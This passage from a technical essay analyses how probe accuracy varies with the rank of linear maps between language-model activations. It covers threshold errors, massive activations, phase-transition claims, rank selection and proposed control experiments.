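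How the probe was trained matters too. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) showed that a regression probe's weight on each principal component is the component's covariance with the target, divided by the sum of its variance and λ/n, where λ is the ridge penalty and n is the number of training examples. Without a penalty, even a tiny chance covariance produces a large weight if the variance is small enough. They fitted probes for people's birth years on 8,000 activations from Llama-2-7B. The 100 components with the most weight held only 35% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight, with the rest spread over a long tail. A low-rank map would delete much of that tail, so an unpenalised probe may need a higher rank than a penalised one for the same property. Their analysis covers continuous targets such as birth year, whereas the forum researcher used logistic regression.

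Their data also give a rough idea of how many components carry one property. Of the 4,096 components, 120 had a covariance with birth year more than three standard errors from zero, compared with about 11 expected by chance. That is closer to the even curve than to the concentrated one, although a few of the 120 might carry most of the information about birth year.

### Why next-token accuracy rises smoothly

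A probe that chooses among C classes has one column of weights per class, and its choice depends only on the differences between the classes' scores. A map therefore needs at most C − 1 directions to preserve those differences exactly. That is one direction for a binary probe and 499 for a probe covering 500 tokens. For a language model's whole vocabulary, C − 1 would exceed the network's width, so the width sets the limit.

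One component may separate verbs from nouns, and a later one may separate two particular names. Even if each distinction became readable suddenly, at its own rank, the average accuracy over thousands of them would rise smoothly. If each doubling of the rank made about the same number of distinctions readable, accuracy would rise by about the same amount per doubling, as it roughly did between the Llama models up to rank 128. The same map can therefore produce a smooth curve for next-token accuracy and a sudden jump for topic accuracy. Plotting accuracy separately for each token would show whether the smooth curve consists of many small jumps.

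### Very large activations

Another possible cause of a late rise is that a few directions with enormous variance take up the first ranks. Transformers often have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, usually including the first one. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, 70–99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component for this reason. How much remains after excluding some tokens depends on the model:

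| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Without the first and special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

The effect also depends on depth. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component accounted for 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer.

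If network A predicts such a component well, a rank-1 map could explain 97% of B's variance without carrying any information about the content of the text. Delisle and Tan found a similar problem in sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

A single dominant component uses up only one rank. In the middle layers of Pythia-160M, the first component held over 90% of the variance and the second held less than 1%. For a probe to stay at chance up to rank 32, about 30 unrelated components would have to come before the useful one, and massive activations produce only a few. Massive activations are an even less likely explanation for the Llama pair if the researcher left out the first token, since that removes their effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They might matter more for Gemma and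 Qwen.

Massive activations could do more harm if the map was trained by gradient descent. Most of the squared error would come from the dominant component, and training might stop before the map had learned much about the smaller components. Raising the rank alone would not fix this. The forum post doesn't describe the fitting in enough detail to check whether this happened.

### A misplaced threshold

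So far we have assumed that the threshold lies midway between the two classes. Suppose instead that the gap is still 4 but the threshold is off by t standard deviations. Accuracy is then the average of Φ(2 − t) and Φ(2 + t):

| Error in the threshold | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| 1 | 92.0% | 0.998 |
| 2 | 75.0% | 0.998 |
| 4 | 51.1% | 0.998 |

In the last row, the probe ranks the texts almost perfectly, but nearly all of them fall on the same side of the threshold.

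A low-rank map can cause this kind of error, and a higher rank can remove it. When we fit a map on general text, its offset sets each omitted component to that component's average over the text. News articles as a group may differ from this average, and a probe trained on B's own activations for news has a threshold that accounts for the difference. Suppose the difference between sport and other news lies in component 5, while what all news articles have in common lies in component 100 and adds 4 standard deviations to every score. From rank 5 to rank 99, the mapped scores lack this shift, so accuracy is 51.1%. At rank 100, accuracy jumps to 97.7%. The map already carries the class information at rank 5, and component 100 only adds the same shift to every article's score.

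A probe's threshold can fail when the probe is applied to a different kind of text. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a probe for compliance in each of 20 domains and tested it in all the others, within a model of about a billion parameters. Average AUROC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains. With the midpoint threshold from the original domain, average accuracy fell slightly, from 90.3% to 88.0%, but it dropped to 55.6% in the worst cases.

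A new threshold doesn't always help, though. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes for risky prompts had an AUROC of 0.996–0.999 on data like their training data, but only 0.701–0.860 on closely matched pairs of risky and harmless prompts. Choosing a new threshold from labelled pairs still left an error of 23–33%, because the direction itself separated the two kinds of prompt less well. Measuring AUROC at each rank would show whether low accuracy comes from the threshold or the direction, but the forum post reports only accuracy.

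### Whether accuracy exaggerates the jump

Researchers have had a similar argument about sudden gains in larger language models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, showed that a model's score can appear to jump even when the model improves smoothly. If an answer counts only when all five of its tokens are right, and errors are independent, increasing the accuracy per token from 60% to 90% raises the score from 8% to 59%. When they replaced exact matching with the number of wrong tokens, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. Over 92% of the sudden gains that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

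Later papers dispute how far the choice of measure explains sudden gains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two multiple-choice tests began to improve only once training loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous measures such as the probability of the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that results from models trained with different random seeds fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that counting wrong tokens rewards answers that look right over answers that are right. It also criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect sudden gains, because results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below their cut-off.

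The argument about all-or-nothing measures applies to stitched language models that have to produce whole answers, but it doesn't explain a late jump in a balanced binary probe. With a midpoint threshold, the probe's accuracy is Φ(G/2), which rises fastest when the gap G is near zero and then levels off. A misplaced threshold reverses this pattern. If the threshold is off by 2 standard deviations, raising the gap from 0 to 2 increases accuracy by only 8 points, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds another 17.

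Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that a small test set can hide weak performance. A gap of 0.1 gives an accuracy of 52%, which would look like chance with 500 test texts because the standard error is about 2 points. About 2,000 texts would halve the standard error. A small test set could make the flat part of a curve look flatter than it is, but it couldn't hide an accuracy of 83% at rank 32.

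The spacing of the ranks matters more. Researchers usually double or quadruple the rank at each step and give each step the same width on the plot. In the even case, going from rank 1 to rank 2 adds 2 points, while going from rank 64 to rank 128 adds 8, so the curve seems to accelerate even though each component adds less than the one before it. Each new component adds 0.77 points on average between ranks 4 and 16, but only 0.07 between ranks 64 and 256. On a linear rank axis, the same curve would be steepest at the start.

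### Is it a phase transition?

The forum researcher calls the rise in topic accuracy a phase transition. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a system at a critical value of some quantity, such as the temperature at which water freezes. To use the term for a rank curve, we would have to show that the change is abrupt, that the critical rank is a property of the two networks, and that something about the networks changes at that rank.

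The published curve has no measurements between ranks 32 and 128, so it doesn't show that the change is abrupt. Even if accuracy did jump at a single rank, that rank would not be a property of the networks. The rank-1 map above moves the jump to rank 1 without changing either network, and truncating the weights or normalising B's activations can move it to other ranks.

The networks don't change as the rank of the map grows. A phase transition such as freezing happens because molecules interact, and it is sharp because there are so many of them. The components in reduced-rank regression don't interact, so raising the rank from 39 to 40 just adds one term to the score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that an S-shaped curve alone is not enough to show a phase transition, and looks for breaks in several continuous measures at the same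 point in training. No one has reported such breaks as the rank of a map increases.

### The proved threshold in random matrix theory

Principal components have a proved phase transition, called the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, but it depends on quantities other than rank. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, introduces it with data that have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + β. The transition concerns whether the first principal component of a finite sample points towards that direction.

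Let N be the number of dimensions, n the number of samples and γ = N/n. For large N and n, *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) gives the squared cosine between the first sample component and the true direction. With background variance 1, it is

(1 − γ/β²)/(1 + γ/β) if γ < β², and 0 otherwise

The critical number of samples is therefore N/β², or 8,192 for 2,048 dimensions and β = 0.5. With fewer samples, the first component has no relation to the true direction. With 20,480 samples the squared cosine between the two is 0.50, and with 40,960 it is 0.73. Using another method may not help below the threshold. *Sparse PCA* (2024) notes that if the direction is equally likely to point anywhere, no method can do better there than a trivial estimate.

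Whether this threshold is crossed depends on signal strength and sample size. Choosing a higher rank changes neither, so a curve of accuracy against rank cannot cross it. Even at the proved transition, the squared cosine rises continuously from zero rather than jumping.

Sample size could still affect the shape of a rank curve. If a direction's signal is well above the statistical threshold, most of the direction lies in one sample component, and a probe that relies on it will improve suddenly when the map includes that component. Below the threshold, the direction is spread thinly over many sample components, so the probe will improve gradually. This is only a rough guide for maps between networks, because predicted components come from a regression and the background variance in real activations is far from equal across directions.

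A variant of the model is more relevant to the choice of rank. *Eigenvalue Crossings and Discontinuous BBP Transitions in Spiked Euclidean Random Matrices* (2026) studies a type of random matrix in which the first component can switch abruptly from background to signal as the signal gets stronger. Below the threshold, the signal is already present in a later component, so keeping only the first component misses it, while keeping more would find it. However, the abrupt switch occurs as the signal's strength changes, rather than the rank.

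### Checks that would separate the explanations

No one appears to have run any of these checks on a low-rank map between two language models:

| Check | What it would distinguish | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Measure accuracy at every rank through the rise | A jump within a few ranks from a gradual rise | None: the Llama topic curve has a gap from 32 to 128 |
| Report AUROC and refit the threshold at each rank | Missing class information from a misplaced threshold | Sadeghi and Becker report AUROC, but only at full rank |
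| Compute the class gap and the probe's weight for each predicted component | A concentrated class difference from an even one | Schouten and Bloem and Emneby and colleagues, within single models |
| Add the components in order of class gap instead of variance | A late position in the order from a need for many directions | Csiszárik and colleagues' task-trained maps, between image networks |
| Remove the dominant component from both networks before fitting | The effect of massive activations from everything else | Delisle and Tan, for sparse autoencoders |
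| Vary the number of texts used to fit the map | A limit on what the data can reveal from the order of the components | None |

The first four tests need no new activations, so a researcher who has kept the full-rank map, the activations and the labels could run them all in an afternoon. Measuring accuracy at rank 64 alone would narrow down the explanations for the Llama topic curve.

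## Overfitting, choosing a rank, and what the chosen rank shows

Raising the rank of a map can't increase its training error, but it can make the map less accurate on new texts. The best rank for new texts depends on the amount of data and the fitting method as well as on the two networks, so it doesn't necessarily equal the number of dimensions the networks share.

### Why accuracy on new texts can fall

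Suppose that Y = XT + E, where T is the map we would find with unlimited data and E is the part of B's activations that T doesn't predict. We treat E as noise whose entries are independent and have variance τ². The least-squares map fits some of this noise along with the signal, and its training predictions are

XW = XT + PE

where P projects onto the space spanned by the columns of X.

If the networks are unrelated, T is zero and the predictions are only fitted noise. Adding the j-th predicted component then lowers the training error by σ_j², the square of its singular value. If we kept the same X and drew new noise, adding that component would raise the expected error by σ_j², because the pattern it fitted doesn't recur.

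Real components mix signal and noise. Bunea, She and Wegkamp (2010), in *Optimal selection of reduced rank estimators of high-dimensional matrices*, proved a bound on how the balance changes with rank. Let θ₁ ≥ θ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of the signal XT, and let q be the rank of X. Up to constant factors, the expected squared distance between the rank-k map's predictions and the signal is at most

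(θ²ₖ₊₁ + θ²ₖ₊₂ + …) + τ²k(d_B + q)

The expression in brackets is the signal the map leaves out, and it shrinks as k grows. The last term is estimation noise, which grows by the same amount with every component. Early components usually carry far more signal than noise, so the error on new texts falls at first. It levels off once the next component's signal is about as large as its noise, and then it rises.

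Probe accuracy follows this pattern less closely because it depends on only one direction of the prediction. A noisy component doesn't affect accuracy if the probe gives it no weight, but it can lower accuracy if the probe weights it heavily, even while the overall prediction error is still falling.

### How ridge regression changes the best rank

Under least squares, the fitted noise in one coordinate of B has an expected squared size of τ²q. Ridge regression multiplies the fit along each of A's principal directions by s²/(s² + λ), so it multiplies the squared noise there by the square of that factor. Suppose A has 100 strong directions with s² = 1,000 and 900 weak ones with s² = 10. With λ = 100, the expected squared noise falls from 1,000τ² to about 90τ². Any signal in the weak directions also shrinks to about 9% of its size, so ridge helps most when the strong directions hold most of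 the signal.

When each component is less noisy, more components are worth keeping. Wu and Pillow predicted the activity of neurons in area V2 from neurons in V1, using the recording from primate visual cortex. Held-out performance peaked at rank 4 without ridge and at rank 7 with it. They conclude that the penalty recovered dimensions of communication that noise had hidden. They chose λ by its error on the test folds, which slightly favours ridge in the comparison. Both analyses used the same neurons and recording, so the best rank does not depend on the brain areas alone.

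### UNLOCK's results at different ranks

Balasubramanian and colleagues transfer capabilities between language models with UNLOCK, a method that fits a map between the top k principal directions of the two models. With 512 questions, the average distance between mapped and real activations increased at high ranks, most clearly beyond about rank 128. They attribute this to overfitting and conclude that low-rank maps capture capabilities better because they filter out spurious information.

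According to their description, they measured this distance on the same questions they used to fit the map. If so, overfitting can't explain the rise. Let P_k be the projection onto the top k left singular vectors of X, and Q_k the projection onto the top k right singular vectors of Y. UNLOCK's predictions on its own training questions are P_kYQ_k, and their total squared error is

‖Y‖² − ‖P_kYQ_k‖²

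Raising k enlarges both projections, so this error can't rise. At rank 512 the projections cover the full span of 512 linearly independent questions, so the predictions equal Y and the error is zero. The average distance, which is not squared, could rise a little between some ranks, but it must also end at zero.

The reported rise has two likely explanations. One is overfitting, which is plausible if the distance was measured on questions not used for the fit. The other is rounding error, because the fit divides by the singular values of X, and the smallest of these can be tiny. Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven found large errors of this kind in 32-bit arithmetic.

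The ranks that worked best for steering don't clearly favour low rank either. Balasubramanian and colleagues used UNLOCK to make models reason step by step without being asked to, and tested them on three sets of maths problems. The table shows the best rank found by grid search and, after "of", the number of questions used for the fit, which is the highest rank possible:

| Receiving model and source | GSM8K | MATH | SVAMP |
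|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B from 14B | 64 of 512 | 64 of 64 | 16 of 64 |
| Qwen1.5-14B from 7B | 4 of 128 | 512 of 512 | 128 of 128 |
| OLMo-2-1B from 7B | 128 of 512 | 256 of 512 | 64 of 64 |
| OLMo-2-7B from 1B | 1,024 of 1,024 | 4 of 128 | 128 of 256 |
| OLMo-2-7B from 13B | 1 of 512 | 128 of 512 | 16 of 16 |
| OLMo-2-13B from 7B | 64 of 64 | 4 of 64 | 16 of 256 |
| Gemma-2-2B from 9B | 1 of 16 | 64 of 64 | 4 of 512 |
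| Gemma-2-9B from 2B | 64 of 128 | 64 of 512 | 1 of 4 |

The median of the 24 chosen ranks is 64, and 21 of them are 128 or lower, which is small compared with the models' widths. But in 8 cases the chosen rank was the highest that the number of questions allowed. At that rank UNLOCK's projections remove nothing, and its map is the ordinary least-squares map for those questions. From OLMo-2-1B to OLMo-2-7B, the best rank was 4 on one set of maths problems and 1,024 on another, so it can't be a fixed number of dimensions that the two models share.

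Some of this variation may be noise from the search. In separate experiments on mathematical reasoning, each task's development set had 32 examples. At that size, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so one of many settings could easily score highest by chance.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also show two failures at high rank, in which Qwen1.5-14B reasoned in Chinese about questions asked in English. Both answers were correct, so the transfer failed in language and format rather than in reasoning. One failure occurred at rank 512 with 512 questions, the same settings the search chose for this pair of models on MATH.

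### What a rank-1 transfer carries

In the three cases where rank 1 was best, the source model determined only the sign of the transferred vector at each layer. This is because every output of a rank-1 map is a multiple of one direction in the receiving model, and UNLOCK rescales the transferred vector to a fixed length. In UNLOCK, that direction is the first singular vector of the receiving model's own activations. Even the sign may be arbitrary, because the capability vector in all three cases was a principal component, and principal components have no natural sign.

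A rank-1 map fitted on four questions raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on SVAMP from 21.0% to 74.3%, compared with 79.3% when the model was asked to reason step by step. Nearly all of the map's gain must have come from shifting Gemma-2-9B's activations along a direction it already used heavily, so the gain is weak evidence of what the model shares with Gemma-2-2B. Steering along that direction without a source model would be a useful control, here and in the other cases.

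Balasubramanian and colleagues offer separate evidence that capabilities are low-dimensional. For each question, they took the difference between the source model's activations with and without the capability. They then estimated the effective number of directions these differences spread over by taking the exponential of the spectral entropy, −Σλ̃_j ln λ̃_j, where λ̃_j is the share of the differences' total squared size along the j-th principal direction. The effective number was between 4 and 12, in models with at least 1,024 dimensions.

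An effective number this low can occur even when there are hundreds of smaller directions. Suppose one direction accounts for 80% of the squared size and 500 others share the remaining 20% equally. The entropy is 1.74, which gives an effective number of 5.7. A large shared direction is likely here, because the calculation doesn't subtract the average difference, and that average is one of the two capability vectors UNLOCK can use. Wu and Pillow describe a similar measure, the participation ratio, which is the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. In the three-coordinate example, the variances 8, 2 and 1 give a ratio of 1.75, although the map needs rank 3 to carry tense.

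### Cross-validation

The most direct way to choose a rank is to fit the map at each rank on some of the texts, test it on the others, and keep the rank that does best. The test should measure how well the map does the task it is meant for. If we want to transfer a probe, we should compare the transferred probe's AUROC at each rank, because the map with the lowest prediction error may leave out a small component that the probe uses.

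Rank curves are often nearly flat around their maximum, so a different split of the data can put the maximum at a very different rank. Wu and Pillow describe a more stable rule, which Semedo and colleagues used on recordings from the visual cortex. The rule selects the smallest rank whose performance is within one standard error of the best.

This rule discards small components even if they are real, and it discards more of them when the test is noisier. Suppose accuracy is 84% at rank 32, 86% at rank 64, 87% at rank 128 and 87.5% at rank 256. The rule gives rank 128 if the standard error is 1 point, rank 64 if it is 2 points, and rank 32 if it is 4 points. A smaller test set would therefore make the networks appear to share fewer dimensions.

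### Penalties and thresholds

Bunea and colleagues choose the rank without held-out data by adding a penalty μ for each unit of rank, so that the quantity to minimise is

‖XM − Y‖² + μ · rank(M)

Adding the j-th predicted component lowers the error by σ_j² and adds μ to the penalty, so the solution keeps a component exactly when σ_j² ≥ μ. The recommended μ is slightly above τ²(√d_B + √q)², which is about the largest squared singular value that fitted noise alone produces. In a simulation with a true rank of 10, the same μ gave both the correct rank and the lowest error. A common alternative, penalizing the sum of the singular values, needed one setting for the correct rank and another for the lowest error.

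The chosen rank estimates how many components of the signal stand out from the noise, and the signal can have far more components than that. Bunea and colleagues give the example of a rank-100 map with only three large singular values. The chosen rank also depends on the number of texts, because a component's squared singular value grows in proportion to that number, while the cutoff stays fixed once q reaches A's width.

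Suppose both networks have width 2,000, so the cutoff is 8,000τ², and the j-th component of the signal has variance 80τ²/j. With n texts, its squared singular value is about 80nτ²/j. For the same two networks, about 100 components pass the cutoff with 10,000 texts, about 1,000 with 100,000 texts, and all 2,000 with a million.

The penalty also assumes that the noise is independent and equally strong in every coordinate. Between two networks, the noise includes everything that B represents and A doesn't, which may vary mostly along a few directions. If 20 of B's 2,000 directions contained all the noise, the fitted noise along each would have a squared size of about 200,000τ², where τ² is now the average noise variance. That is 25 times the cutoff, so the penalty would keep about 20 components of pure noise. Estimating τ² from the residuals also requires more texts than the rank of X, which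 we usually don't have when there are fewer texts than coordinates.

A related rule comes from Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*. They consider a large square matrix that is the sum of a low-rank signal and independent noise, and ask which singular values to keep so that the result is as close as possible to the signal. For a d-by-d matrix, the best cutoff is

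(4/√3)√d τ ≈ 2.31√d τ

If we don't know τ, we can use 2.858 times the median singular value as the threshold for a square matrix. The constant is different for rectangular matrices. To use the rule for a map between networks, we can apply it to UᵀY, where the columns of U are the left singular vectors of X. This matrix has the same nonzero singular values as XW, and the noise in each of its entries has variance τ².

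Gavish and Donoho's rule chooses a cutoff to reduce error, not to estimate the true rank. In one of their examples, a 100-by-100 matrix has two signal components, of size 2.5 and 1.7, and is scaled so that noise alone produces singular values up to about 2. The noise inflates the observed values to about 2.90 and 2.29. Both stand out from the noise, but the cutoff of 2.31 keeps only the larger. The estimated directions of the weaker component are so inaccurate that including it would increase the error. Across all signals of a given rank, the rule's worst-case error is three-fifths of the worst-case error from keeping the true number of components.

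The version based on the median assumes that at least half of the singular values are noise. If A predicts most of B's directions to some extent, the median singular value contains signal, which makes the cutoff too high. This version therefore already assumes that the rank is low, which we might want to use it to show.

### The 99% saturation rank

*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* uses reduced-rank regression to map language-model activations to the brain activity of people who listened to a podcast, watched a film or listened to stories. The saturation rank, at which performance reaches 99% of its maximum, was typically in the tens, or 1–3% of the models' width, and averaged 20 for the podcast. Low-rank maps often predicted held-out responses better than a map from the full activations did.

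They also learned the subspace from all but one participant, then refitted only the map from that subspace to the remaining participant's brain activity. For the podcast and the stories, accuracy levelled off at about the same rank as it did when the subspace was learned with that participant's data, so the low-rank space is not specific to individual recordings.

The exact saturation rank depends on several choices. For some combinations of model and layer, it rose by about 1,000 when the researchers included percentiles of performance whose maximum correlation was 0.005 or less. They also replaced each curve with its running maximum, so a decline at high rank doesn't affect the result.

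A more basic problem is that the saturation rank depends only on how accuracy compares with its own maximum. If a map transfers no useful information, accuracy stays at chance and so reaches 99% of its maximum at the lowest rank tested. If accuracy is still rising at the highest rank tested, the saturation rank depends on where testing stopped. The saturation rank is therefore hard to interpret without the transfer accuracy and the native accuracy.

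### From a sufficient rank to a shared subspace

When a rank-k map does a task as well as the full-rank map, we can conclude that the networks share a k-dimensional subspace only if we assume that the task uses everything they share, that no other map would do as well with fewer directions, and that the texts vary in all the relevant ways.

Let m be the smallest number of directions that any map needs for the task, and let D be the number of dimensions the networks share. A successful map needs k ≥ m, and networks that share enough for the task have D ≥ m. These inequalities don't determine whether k is larger or smaller than D, so the first two assumptions fail. For a binary probe, m is 1 because a rank-1 map built from the probe preserves the probe's scores.

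In the earlier four-coordinate example, the networks share topic, length and tense, so D is 3. Reduced-rank regression carries length at rank 1, which is below D. Reducing both networks to their principal components carries tense only at rank 4, which is above D, because one of the four directions captures variation that the networks don't share.

In the brain recordings, the number of dimensions needed depended on the fitting method as well as on the model and the brain. With the same activations and brain data, reduced-rank regression saturated at tens of dimensions, while principal components of the activations generally needed hundreds.

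The choice of texts can affect the rank, because a map can only reveal directions along which the activations vary across those texts. Wu and Pillow make the same point about the visual cortex, where Semedo and colleagues fitted a separate map for each orientation of a striped pattern. Communication between two areas can be low-dimensional for each orientation but high-dimensional across all of them. Similarly, a rank-10 map might be enough for film reviews and another rank-10 map for legal contracts, but a single map for both would need rank 20 if the two sets of directions don't overlap.

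In the brain study, subspaces learned from one dataset worked only partly on another. The loss was larger for pairs of datasets whose principal components also transferred poorly (r = 0.58), which suggests that differences in the language people heard were part of the cause. The kind of recording also seemed to matter. The favoured linguistic features were similar in the two datasets recorded with electrodes inside the brain (r = 0.70), but neither dataset's features resembled those of the brain scans (r = −0.11 and −0.12).

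Saying that two language models "share" what a map carries can also mislead. The models always process the same text, so part of what the map carries may come from that text and not from anything both models learned. Wu and Pillow warn of a similar problem in the brain, where activity in two areas can be correlated because a third area drives both.

We can measure this part using a network with random weights. In the brain scans, activations a quarter of the way through an untrained GPT-2 significantly predicted 316,842 locations, compared with 342,502 for the trained model. Significant prediction alone is therefore weak evidence of learned structure, though these counts use a lenient criterion and don't measure how strong the predictions were. The effect seems much smaller between the language models in *Linear operators between language model families*, where the score excludes what the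 current token predicts.

A stronger test would fit the k directions on one set of texts and evaluate them, unchanged, on other texts and many tasks. It would then remove those directions from A's activations and fit a new map from what remains. If the new map still transferred the tasks well, the networks would share more than k dimensions. Even then, D might not have a definite value, because the strength of the relation can decline gradually from one direction to the next.

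### What a flat curve shows

When accuracy doesn't change with rank, the interpretation depends mostly on how high the accuracy is. A flat curve close to native accuracy means that the first few components already carry what the task needs. A flat curve near chance, like some of those between Gemma and Qwen in the forum study, could mean that the networks share little, but several other causes would produce the same curve.

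Too little data is one of them. The Llama maps worked well on the same 10,000 prompts, but this doesn't show that 10,000 were enough for Gemma and Qwen. By Bunea and colleagues' cutoff, the number of prompts needed to detect a component is inversely proportional to its variance, so a shared component with a tenth as much variance between families as within one needs about ten times as many prompts. Refitting the map on half the prompts would help check this. If accuracy drops noticeably, more prompts would probably raise it.

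The layers may also be a bad match. The forum researcher chose the Gemma and Qwen layers by CKA, but sentiment may be easier to transfer between other layers. Repeating the test at all 81 pairs of layers would show whether it is. Misaligned tokens would lower accuracy at every pair, so the text positions need a separate check.

Transfer accuracy can also stay flat as rank increases because a probe in the source network is inaccurate to begin with, even if native accuracy in the receiving network is high. If a probe trained on the source's own activations reaches only 60%, we can't expect a transferred probe to do much better at any rank. We therefore need native probes in both networks before we attribute a flat curve to the map.

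A positive control would test the whole procedure. We randomly rotate the receiving network's activations, add noise, and treat the result as the source network's activations. Without noise, a full-rank map fitted on enough texts should restore the probe's native accuracy, so a curve that stays flat up to full rank would suggest a fault in the procedure. We can then add noise until the map explains as much held-out variance as the real map between families does. If the control curve rises with rank but the real one stays flat, the real networks probably don't share the information the probe needs in a linear form. If both curves are flat, the test is too weak at that level of similarity to show whether they share it.
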